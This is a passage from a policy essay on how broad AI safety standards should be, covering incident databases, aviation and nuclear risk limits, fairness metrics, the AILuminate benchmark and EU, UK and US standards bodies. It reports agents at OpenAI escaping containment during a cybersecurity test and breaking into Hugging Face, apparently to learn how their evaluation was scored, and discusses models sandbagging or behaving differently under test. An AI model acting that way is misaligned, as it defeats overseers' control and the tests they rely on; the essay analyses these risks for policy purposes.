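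This hazard had been foreseen. Between March and June, METR had published an assessment based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracked cybersecurity, and the agents that broke out were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

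The incident caused no reported deaths, and nothing suggests that it came near the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53. It still shows that putting a risk on the short list gives little protection if the developer cannot contain the model it is testing.

### Would a broader standard have helped?

The developers' documents covered each of these harms at least in part. Delusion had the least coverage, since OpenAI did not make its guidance on users' ungrounded beliefs more explicit until October 2025.

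| Harm | What the developer had done beforehand | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide after long conversations | Named it and tested for it | Tests with longer conversations, and a limit |
| Sycophancy and emotional reliance | Discouraged or studied them, with no launch test | A test that could block release |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Banned them in its terms of use | A test and limit before launch |
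| Break-in at Hugging Face | Named it and tested for it | Stronger containment and monitoring |

A standard that only named more risks would probably have changed little. A required test for sycophancy could have made a difference, but only if a bad result stopped the launch. OpenAI's expert testers had already warned the company, but it gave more weight to users' approval. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such problems, even when it can measure them only roughly. A standard could require OpenAI to keep that promise and its competitors to follow the same rule.

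The suicides are harder to classify. OpenAI had tested its models' answers about suicide, but it has acknowledged that long conversations are particularly challenging. OpenAI could have passed a broad standard that required only short test conversations. A standard that required long ones would have had a better chance of finding the problem, though nobody can know whether it would have saved a particular person.

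Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI failed to test Grok for sexual images or tested it and accepted the result. A standard with a strict limit on such images would have covered both possibilities. It would have done less about the stand-alone apps, unless the developers of their underlying models also had to remove the ability to generate these images.

A longer list of risks would not have helped at Hugging Face. OpenAI needed better control of a risk it was already studying, and extra duties on other risks could conceivably have distracted the staff responsible. The three cases therefore support a standard that treats each risk in more depth and also covers more kinds of harm to users.

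### What incident databases count

Three cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. The AI Incident Database provides a larger one. It collects reports, mostly from the press, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The report's examples include a shopper whom face recognition wrongly identified as a thief, deepfake intimate images, and a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide. All of these are outside the usual short list.

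The recorded incidents support the claim that short lists miss harms people suffer, but the totals are a poor measure of how common each harm is. A single entry can represent one wrongful accusation or thousands of images. Reporters are also more likely to hear about some harms than others. A bereaved family may file a lawsuit that journalists can quote, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model was involved. A rising total can mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it.

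Dangerous behaviour inside AI companies is just as easy to miss. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. Like the database of near misses that Kasirzadeh proposed, this log would make the record represent short-list hazards more fairly.

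Company data can reveal harms on a scale that press reports do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives a total of more than 800 million users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect.

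These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. If the model's replies raised the risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 1.2 million people, there would be 120 more deaths. If they lowered the risk by the same amount, there would be 120 fewer. An incident database might record some of the additional deaths, but it would never record the lives saved.

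### Why counts cannot rank rare and frequent harms

Even a complete and accurate record of past incidents would be very weak evidence of how likely a rare catastrophe is. ChatGPT has been public for about four years, and no one has used a chatbot to start a pandemic in that time. If the chance of such a pandemic were 1 in 1,000 a year, four years without one would be 99.6 percent likely, and if it were 1 in 100,000, 99.996 percent likely. The record fits both figures almost equally well, though the first implies a hundred times as many expected deaths.

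The past four years are also a poor guide to the next four, because the models keep becoming more capable. A low count can have opposite explanations. There may have been no biological attacks because the danger was small, or because developers tested for it and added safeguards. In the second case, removing the safeguards because the count is low could make attacks more likely.

This doesn't mean that speculative dangers should automatically outrank recorded ones. People can study frequent harms, estimate how much a safeguard helps, and correct it if it fails. How much weight each kind of danger deserves also depends partly on values, which incident data can't determine.

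Incidents are a better guide to what developers should test next. Brooks's delusion developed over weeks, so a test that ends after a few messages is unlikely to catch a similar case. The agents at OpenAI worked together, so testing one agent at a time could miss the behaviour that made the break-in possible.

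## Can every kind of harm be measured and given a limit?

Incidents can suggest what developers should test, but a strict limit also requires a way to measure the harm and a decision about how much of it to tolerate. OpenAI made measurability a condition for including a risk in its framework. Measurability would be a good argument for a short list of risks if severe hazards were much easier to measure than discrimination or loss of privacy.

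### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation has perhaps the best-known numerical criterion for acceptable risk. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets lower probability limits for failures that would do more harm.

| Severity of the failure | Example of its effects | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
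|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The limit of 1 in a billion applies to each possible failure, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is limited to a hundredth of that rate, or once in a billion flight-hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, any one of these failures would happen about once in 330 years at that rate.

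Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, and each fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The FAA also requires manufacturers to show that no single failure would be catastrophic. Manufacturers should also look for shared causes that could disable both pumps.

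In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these figures the risk is tolerable, but the law requires operators to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR treats large accidents separately. In a consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), it classes the risk of accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people as unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives a death toll but no probability.

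The British regulator avoids treating these numbers as more exact than they are. In its existing principles, it tells inspectors to avoid arguments about whether a small recalculation would bring an estimate below a target, because recalculating does not make an unsafe plant safe. In July 2026, it proposed calling the figures "risk indicators" instead of "targets", because inspectors mainly use them to decide where to concentrate (ONR, 2026). It planned to publish the final version by the end of the year.

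Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that their products meet it. The form of the limit varies. Food regulators set maximum levels for pesticide residues, while drug regulators weigh each medicine's benefits against its harms and keep monitoring it after release. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set their own thresholds, even under the EU's Code of Practice.

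### Why AI developers measure capability

A limit like the FAA's needs a unit of exposure, and AI has no good equivalent of the flight-hour. Flight-hours are similar enough that engineers can count failures per hour. A conversation about a recipe has little in common with one about suicide, so a chatbot's failure rate per conversation depends heavily on who is using it and why.

AI developers also can't calculate a model's failure rate from its parts, as engineers can for a system with two pumps, because nobody knows how to divide a model into components with known, independent failure rates. A developer can use a second copy of the model to check the first, but the same trick may work on both. For the most severe hazards, there have been too few accidents to estimate a failure rate directly.

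Developers therefore test what a model can do and use the result as a proxy for risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, analysed the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. The company used test scores and red-teaming results to infer the risk of a catastrophe, which it could not observe. She applied two criteria from the social sciences. A measurement is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if different evaluators get consistent results.

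Capability tests have a validity problem. Ziosi and colleagues note that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who might want to attack and how. Two models with the same score on a virology test pose different risks if one is open to anybody and the other only to vetted laboratories. A capability threshold is still useful for a hazard that requires unusual ability, because a model that can't help with a pathogen adds little danger, whoever uses it.

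That reasoning fails for harms that require little ability. A weak model can rank women below equally qualified men or disclose someone's medical history. A capability test would put this model in the lowest tier, with the fewest safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that criteria centred on capability are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

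Whether a practice violates someone's rights can also depend on the reasons for it. If a tool rejects more women than men for a warehouse job because it tests whether applicants can lift heavy boxes, a court may ask whether the job really requires lifting and whether the employer could have used a less harmful test. The court can't answer these questions from the rejection rate alone. Some researchers have still proposed thresholds for discrimination and deception. Others, according to Ziosi and colleagues, see serious conceptual and practical difficulties in describing such harms in risk management terms.

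A more fundamental objection, that nobody should set an acceptable number of rights violations, seems too strong. Regulators already set numerical limits on the risk of death, even though people have a right to life. A nuclear operator that meets ONR's figures has no permission to kill anyone, and a victim's family can still go to court. Similarly, a standard could limit how often a model reveals personal data without taking away anyone's right to complain about a single disclosure.

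### What standards experts said about fairness

Fairness is a good test of whether standards can deal with such harms, because researchers have studied it for years and anti-discrimination law already exists. Roberts and Ziosi chose it as the case study for their 50 interviews. Most interviewees thought international standards could do something to make language models fairer, but the interviews identified four obstacles:

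- Companies have little incentive to adopt the standards. Certification could help, but a certificate may lose its value soon after a company gets it because models change so often.
- Fairness involves value judgements, while standards bodies are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds.
- Taking part is expensive. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid industry experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.
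- The process is slow. An ISO standard takes between 18 months and three years to develop, and new members sometimes reopen questions on which a committee had nearly agreed.

The value judgements are probably the hardest of these to deal with, because more money and faster procedures would not remove them. One interviewee gave the example of the US four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. The interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK because of its equality laws.

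The hiring tool described earlier would not raise suspicion under the rule, even though it shortlisted 300 men and 240 women from 1,000 matched pairs of CVs that differed only in the names. The women's rate is exactly 80 percent of the men's, which the rule allows.

A standards body can avoid this disagreement by staying abstract. One technical report from ISO and IEC treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. That makes consensus easier, but a company that follows the report still has to decide which differences between groups are unfair.

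Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies standardise well-established issues and management procedures, while faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, write detailed technical specifications. A standard for shipping containers that gives the dimensions and required strength is enough to build and test one. For AI, a standard might require a company to test for bias, record the result and act on it, while a separate specification would supply the test questions and scoring method, and could change as models changed.

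This would help with the slow pace of standards bodies, but it would not settle the value judgements. Somebody would still have to choose the questions and the pass mark, and under this proposal that could be a small technical organisation. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee, by comparison, has 45 participating countries, though richer ones send larger delegations. The formal standard should therefore at least require whoever writes the specification to explain which idea of fairness it uses and who was consulted.

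### Why fairness measures conflict

Even if a committee agreed on its values, it would be mathematically impossible to make several reasonable measures of fairness all equal across groups, except in special cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova is known for an identity that shows why.

Suppose a welfare office uses a tool built on a foundation model to check unusual benefit claims for fraud. Four quantities matter:

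- the base rate, *p*, is the share of these claims that are fraudulent;
- the true positive rate, *TPR*, is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags;
- the positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent;
- the false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of honest claims that the tool flags by mistake.

If there are *N* claims, *pN* of them are fraudulent, and the tool flags *TPR × pN* of these. For every fraudulent claim it flags, it also flags (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* honest ones. Multiplying these gives the number of honest claims flagged. Dividing by the total number of honest claims, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the identity:

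*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*

Suppose the tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 for two groups of claimants, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Honest claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

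The tool is fair by two measures, since it finds the same share of fraud in both groups and its flags are equally likely to be right in both. But an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as an honest person in group B, which seems plainly unfair to the person in group A.

The office could reduce the false positive rate in group A to 5 percent by flagging fewer claims there. If 80 percent of the tool's flags in that group still had to be right, it would then find only 100 of the group's 500 fraudulent claims. Or the office could make the rates equal by raising group B's to 20 percent, but the tool would then wrongly flag more honest people. If it still found 160 fraudulent claims in group B, it would also flag 160 honest ones, so half of its flags there would be wrong.

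A more accurate tool would help, but it would not remove the conflict. If *PPV* and *TPR* both rose to 0.95, the false positive rates would fall to 5 percent and 1.25 percent. Far fewer honest people would face an investigation, but the rate in group A would still be four times as high as in the other group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, if the tool flags no honest claims, or if it flags no fraudulent ones.

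The base rates may also be wrong. If officials have investigated group A more often in the past, they will have found more of its fraud, and the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. A tool trained on those records could then look accurate because testers check it against the same distorted data.

Fairness is therefore quite easy to measure in a product like this one, and a committee could set a limit on any of these rates, but it cannot require all of them to be equal. Which rate to limit depends on how the product is used. In fraud investigations, the case for limiting false positives is strong because they harm innocent people. For a tool that finds pupils who need extra help, missed cases may matter more. This is another reason to set fairness limits in standards for particular products.

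These measures are harder to apply to the foundation model itself. Roberts and Ziosi note that many existing standards were designed for systems that sort people or things into categories, while a language model produces text. If a chatbot writes a warmer reference letter for one applicant than for another, testers have no flag to count. They can ask the model to rank paired CVs, as in the hiring example, but a good result would not show that its letters were fair.

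### AILuminate and the problem with averages

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has tried to measure many kinds of harm in the same way. Its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to requests that could lead to harm. The benchmark's twelve categories are violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. Version 1.0 appeared in December 2024 with over 24,000 test prompts, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The blog mguhlin describes a version 1.1.

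The method is the same for each category. Testers send the prompts to a chatbot, and other AI models judge which of its responses break the benchmark's written rules. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the percentage of responses that break the rules determines a grade, from "Poor" to "Excellent", for each hazard and for the system overall.

Several leading models received grades of "Good" or "Very Good", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The grades from tests without jailbreaks are therefore a better guide to how a chatbot responds to a careless or distressed user than to how it responds to a determined attacker.

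The grades are also relative. A good grade means that a system seems no riskier than a reference set of available models, and MLCommons warns that it does not mean the system is free of risk. This makes the grades useful for choosing between chatbots but weaker as an acceptance criterion. If all the available models gave dangerous advice about medicines, one that gave slightly less of it could still get a good grade.

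An overall score can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a chatbot is tested on 2,000 prompts in each of twelve categories. It gives no bad responses in eleven categories, but it gives bad responses to 12 percent of the prompts about child sexual exploitation. That is 240 bad responses out of 24,000, or an average of 1 percent. A standard that set a limit of 2 percent on the average would pass this chatbot, just as it would pass one that failed on 1 percent of the prompts in every category.

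Anyone who looked at AILuminate's separate grades for each hazard would see the problem. A standard should therefore set a limit for each category. These limits should also differ, because an average counts a response that infringes copyright the same as one that helps someone make a nerve agent.

Even a perfect score in one category leaves some doubt. If a model gives no bad responses to 2,000 prompts, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.15 percent. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If ChatGPT failed at that rate and sent each of them just one response, 1,800 of those responses would be bad.

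Real failure rates could also be much higher than the test suggests, because the benchmark's prompts are not real messages from users. MLCommons acknowledges this, and also that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors by the models that judge the responses. MLCommons explains that the chat benchmark covers single exchanges. It would therefore miss slowly developing delusions like Allan Brooks's. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organization is also working on tests for AI agents and for images.

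The benchmark shows that testers can measure many kinds of harmful response at once, from weapons to defamation. But it mostly measures what a model will write. The hate category tests whether a chatbot produces abuse about a minority, but a hiring tool built on a model that passes could still rank that minority's members unfairly. The weapons category tests whether the model refuses to help, not whether any help it gave would work.

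### Severe risks are hard to measure too

To test whether a model's help would work, researchers can give it to people and watch what they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

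This is better evidence than a written test, because laboratory work requires practical skills that a model may not be able to teach. The result is reassuring about those models, but a trial can find "no significant difference" when a real difference exists. Suppose, in a trial of the same size, 5 of 76 people without a model finished the tasks and 10 of 77 people with one did. The success rate would be nearly twice as high with the model, but even if the model had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance almost one time in five. A trial would need many more people to detect such an effect reliably, and doubling the number of people who could make a dangerous pathogen would matter a great deal.

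Such results also go out of date quickly. Researchers need months to recruit people, run the experiment and analyse the data. By the time the trial's results appeared, developers had released more capable models, and they have released several more since. Repeating the trial before every release would be slow and expensive, but a developer that relied on the old result would be assuming that newer models were no more helpful than the ones tested.

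Developers run their own biological evaluations, but outsiders have trouble comparing them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, found that methods, baselines and reporting formats differed between companies. For example, one company might report that its model helped novices more than a search engine did, and another that its model scored higher than experts on an exam. A regulator couldn't tell from these results which model was more dangerous.

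GovAI also found that evaluations concentrated on the publicly released version of a model. They covered trusted access programmes, under which vetted users may get a version with fewer restrictions, less consistently. GovAI recommended that companies test these versions, use a standard format to describe how much help a model gives, and state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold. This would make companies' results easier to compare, but a standard format would not show how often someone would use that help in an attack.

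Capability tests can also underestimate a model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. A model may therefore score below a threshold only because the evaluators did not find the best way to use it.

A model that recognises a test might refuse a dangerous request from an evaluator but help an ordinary user, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that models' growing capabilities might make assessments less accurate, particularly for agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, are a worrying example.

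The same problem could affect tests for bias or sycophancy, but developers can compare those results with ordinary use, where there are many conversations to study and failures usually do limited harm. They can't check tests for pandemic risk this way. A misleading test is more dangerous for severe hazards because there may be no other warning.

Some researchers are trying to estimate severe risks more directly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that splits an attack into steps, estimates how likely each step is without AI, and uses test results to judge how much a model would change that likelihood. Combining the estimates for each step gives an overall estimate. Other researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

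This is closer to how engineers assess an aircraft, but the uncertainty can be very large. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low. If all the errors were in the same direction, the overall estimate would be wrong by a factor of 243. If that estimate were 1 in 100,000 a year, the true probability could then be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 24 million. On ONR's scale for accidents that kill 100 or more people, that range runs from clearly unacceptable to too low for inspectors to pursue.

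Even defining a catastrophe involves value judgements. Kasirzadeh examined Anthropic's first policy, which referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. She asked why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and who had the authority to decide. Still, people disagree much less about whether mass death is a harm than about which hiring procedure is fair.

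### Which harms can have limits now

Measurability does not separate the short list from other harms very well. Each harm lacks something different.

| Harm | What testers can count | What is missing for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | Requests that produce an image | Mainly a decision about the acceptable failure rate |
| Unsafe replies about suicide | Unsafe replies in realistic conversations | Good evidence of how replies affect deaths |
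| Unfair ranking of job applicants | Error and selection rates for each group | Agreement on which rates should be equal |
| Help with a biological weapon | Test scores and novices' success in a laboratory | A credible estimate of how often help would lead to an attack |
| Loss of control | Attempts to escape or deceive during tests | Confidence that the model behaves the same way elsewhere |
| Gradual loss of trust in the news | Answers to surveys | A way to isolate one model's effect |

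Sexual images are among the easiest harms to measure and limit, although they are not on the usual short list of risks. Testers can send a model several thousand requests for them and count how many succeed. Biological weapons are on almost every short list, but their risk is much harder to measure and limit this way. A standard that included only harms that can be measured well might therefore have to drop some of the hazards that worry people most.

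Aviation regulation offers a way to deal with hazards whose probability nobody can estimate. The FAA exempts some cabin safety equipment from its probability requirements because too many different things can lead to an evacuation, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. AI standards could do the same for loss of control. They could require a developer to isolate a model from the internet during dangerous tests and to show that staff can shut it down, without requiring an estimate of the probability that the model will try to escape.

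Medicines may be a better comparison for emotional reliance on chatbots. Some users may benefit from talking to a chatbot and others may be harmed, so a limit on the amount of reliance could be wrong for both groups. A regulator could instead ask for evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, particularly for teenagers, and require the company to keep collecting evidence after release. As in a drug trial, collecting this evidence would require real users and a comparison group, which a benchmark does not provide.

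Meeting the limit on one harm can also make it harder to meet the limit on another. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training methods that improved one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A developer that retrains a model to meet one limit should repeat the tests for the others before releasing it.

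## What breadth costs and who decides the list

Each limit in a standard adds a test that developers must repeat before every release, so a longer list of risks means more testing. The list may also take longer to write, and someone needs the authority to decide what goes on it.

### How testing grows with the list

Suppose a standard allows a chatbot to give a harmful response to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of a given kind. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p* needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

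(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 0.1 percent, it requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A standard that covered twelve categories of harm, as the AILuminate benchmark does, in ten languages would have 120 combinations to test. At 3,000 trials each, that comes to 360,000 trials, 15 times the number of prompts in AILuminate's first version.

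Even this number is optimistic, because a single failure means the model fails the test. A model twice as safe as the limit requires would usually fail such a test by bad luck. Testers can allow a few failures, but then they need more trials to reach the same confidence.

| Failures allowed per combination | Trials per combination | Trials for 120 combinations | Chance that a model with half the permitted failure rate passes one test |
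|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 360,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 756,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 2.04 million | 76% |

Breadth also makes a good model more likely to fail a test by chance. A model that failed only once in 60,000 requests would pass each test without a failure about 95 percent of the time, but it would pass all 120 tests only about once in 400 attempts. A broad standard therefore needs rules for retesting, or larger tests that tolerate a few failures.

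The same number of trials can cost very different amounts, however, depending on who grades them and how long they are. If a computer can generate and grade a short response for one US cent, 360,000 of them cost $3,600. If a person spends two minutes checking each one, the work takes 12,000 hours, or nearly seven years for one full-time employee. Developers can have people check a sample and let a model grade the rest, though the model will make mistakes. Long conversations, which matter for delusions and emotional reliance, cost more because 360,000 conversations of 50 exchanges each would contain 18 million responses.

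Some tests on the short list can't be automated like this. Hong and colleagues' biology trial, for example, needed 153 novices and a real laboratory. Adding ordinary harms such as defamation and hate to a standard is probably cheap compared with testing one severe hazard thoroughly, at least where short conversations are enough to test for them.

### Which costs firms can share

Developers can share the cost of designing tests. One organisation can write the prompts, have native speakers adapt them and check the automated graders, and every developer can use the tests. The organisation has to keep some prompts secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. But each developer still has to run the tests on its own models, investigate the failures, fix them and keep records.

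These costs fall hardest on small developers. A testing programme that costs $500,000 a year would take 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.1 percent for one that earns $500 million, the level at which most of the duties in California's SB 53 begin.

The evidence on compliance costs in the EU consists of forecasts. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system, the procedures a firm uses to control its own work, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

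These figures predate the final Act and its rules for foundation models, and they don't show what each additional risk would cost. But they suggest that a small firm's largest expense may be having a compliance system at all. The firm would need much the same procedures for keeping records and handling complaints whether a standard covered four risks or twelve. A short list would then save it less than an exemption or a simpler procedure would.

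A short list of risks for foundation models can also move costs to smaller companies. If a model's developer has no duty to test for bias, each firm that builds a hiring tool on the model must do all that testing itself. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm.

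### Why the EU's standards for AI ran late

Critics of breadth can point to the EU, where standards bodies have struggled to write standards for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights together. These standards are for high-risk AI systems, not foundation models. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring among its examples of high-risk uses.

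In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, and their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the committee missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development.

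The 2026 amendment to the AI Act cites the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Much of the delay was predictable from the timetable. The Commission allowed 23 months, while Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest that an ISO standard takes 18 months to three years. Legislators published the final Act only in July 2024, so the committee had nine months with a settled text before its first deadline. An expert new to standards work when the request arrived would probably have had only a few months left after learning the process.

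CEN and CENELEC seem to have seen procedure as a large part of the problem. In October 2025 they gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts and let the committee publish a standard without a final vote if members had approved it in an earlier vote. These changes could speed up drafting, but they could not settle a disagreement about what counts as fair.

Such disagreements probably contributed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of a "representative" dataset, which the request required the committee to deal with. Representativeness could be a mathematical property, a legal question or a moral one. The institute contrasts this with the US standard for children's car seats. That standard is over 18,000 words long and even fixes the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes, but its drafters largely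 agreed on what they were trying to prevent.

The order in which the standards appeared is weak evidence that breadth mattered. A quality management standard tells a company how to organise its work, so its drafters can avoid deciding how much bias is too much. But the unfinished standards include one on cybersecurity, which raises far fewer questions about rights. If fundamental rights had been the main obstacle, the committee should have finished the cybersecurity standard much earlier.

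The range of uses may have caused more trouble than the range of harms. JTC 21 had to write requirements that would work for both a surgical robot and a credit score. Even a committee concerned only with physical safety would have struggled to write one accuracy test for a surgical robot, a gas network and a self-driving tractor. On this evidence, the timetable and procedure explain most of the delay. Standards written for a narrower request would probably have been late too, though perhaps by less.

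### Faster and slower ways to write a broad list

Another formal project has moved slowly. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee proposed *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (TS 25568) as a technical specification, which is less demanding than a full international standard. It would cover the sources of risk, the people who face it, and ways to analyse and reduce it throughout a system's life. Its scope includes no fixed list of harms and no limits. A ballot on whether to begin the project opened on 30 October 2024, and a public catalogue still listed it at that stage in November 2025. Catalogues can be out of date, so the listing is weak evidence of how far drafting had got, but it gives no sign that leaving out limits made the formal procedure quick.

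NIST was much faster, publishing its broad profile for generative AI about nine months after the executive order that called for it. NIST consulted the public but did not need a vote among dozens of countries, and the profile set no pass marks. The EU's Code of Practice, which covers fewer risks in more depth, went from first draft to final text in eight months under independent chairs. Reaching formal consensus and agreeing on limits take a long time, but naming many risks need not.

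NIST is now trying to combine the two methods. In its "zero drafts" pilot, it writes an early text, asks the public to comment and then submits the result to a standards body. The aims are faster standards and wider participation (NIST, 2026). The first two subjects are how to test AI systems and how to document datasets and models. These are sensible places to start because both procedures could serve a long or a short list of risks. However, each draft must still go through the later stages of consensus, where a committee may reopen anything NIST thought it had settled.

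As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission relies on the Code of Practice instead, though only harmonised standards give a company a presumption of conformity. If the Commission does request standards, it should specify which risks they must cover before it sets a deadline. Otherwise, a technical committee could have to settle the dispute over discrimination that the Code's drafters left unresolved.

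### How the British and US governments narrowed their lists

Governments can change a list of risks much faster than a standards body can write one. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons (Rough, 2026), the British government described AI safety in 2023 as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition is broad enough to include discrimination. The government set up its AI Safety Institute the same year.

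In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) quotes an MP who objected that the institute had turned away from discrimination and human rights "to concentrate solely on cyber-crime, biohacking and national security harms". This exaggerates the change, since the government also announced a criminal misuse team whose work would include AI-generated sexual images of children, and the institute later surveyed people about their use of AI for emotional support. But ministers dropped bias from the institute's remit because their priorities had changed, without any new finding that biased models had become less harmful.

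The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In March 2026, NIST listed CAISI's areas of focus as the adoption of AI in the US economy, international support for US AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The list does not include discrimination or users' mental health. CAISI coordinates tests of models' abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

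The government dropped some contested judgements from CAISI's remit but added others. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, NIST should also examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and CAISI has published work on the subject. This requires evaluators to judge political speech, which supporters of a short list usually want safety bodies to avoid.

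### The instruction to revise NIST's framework

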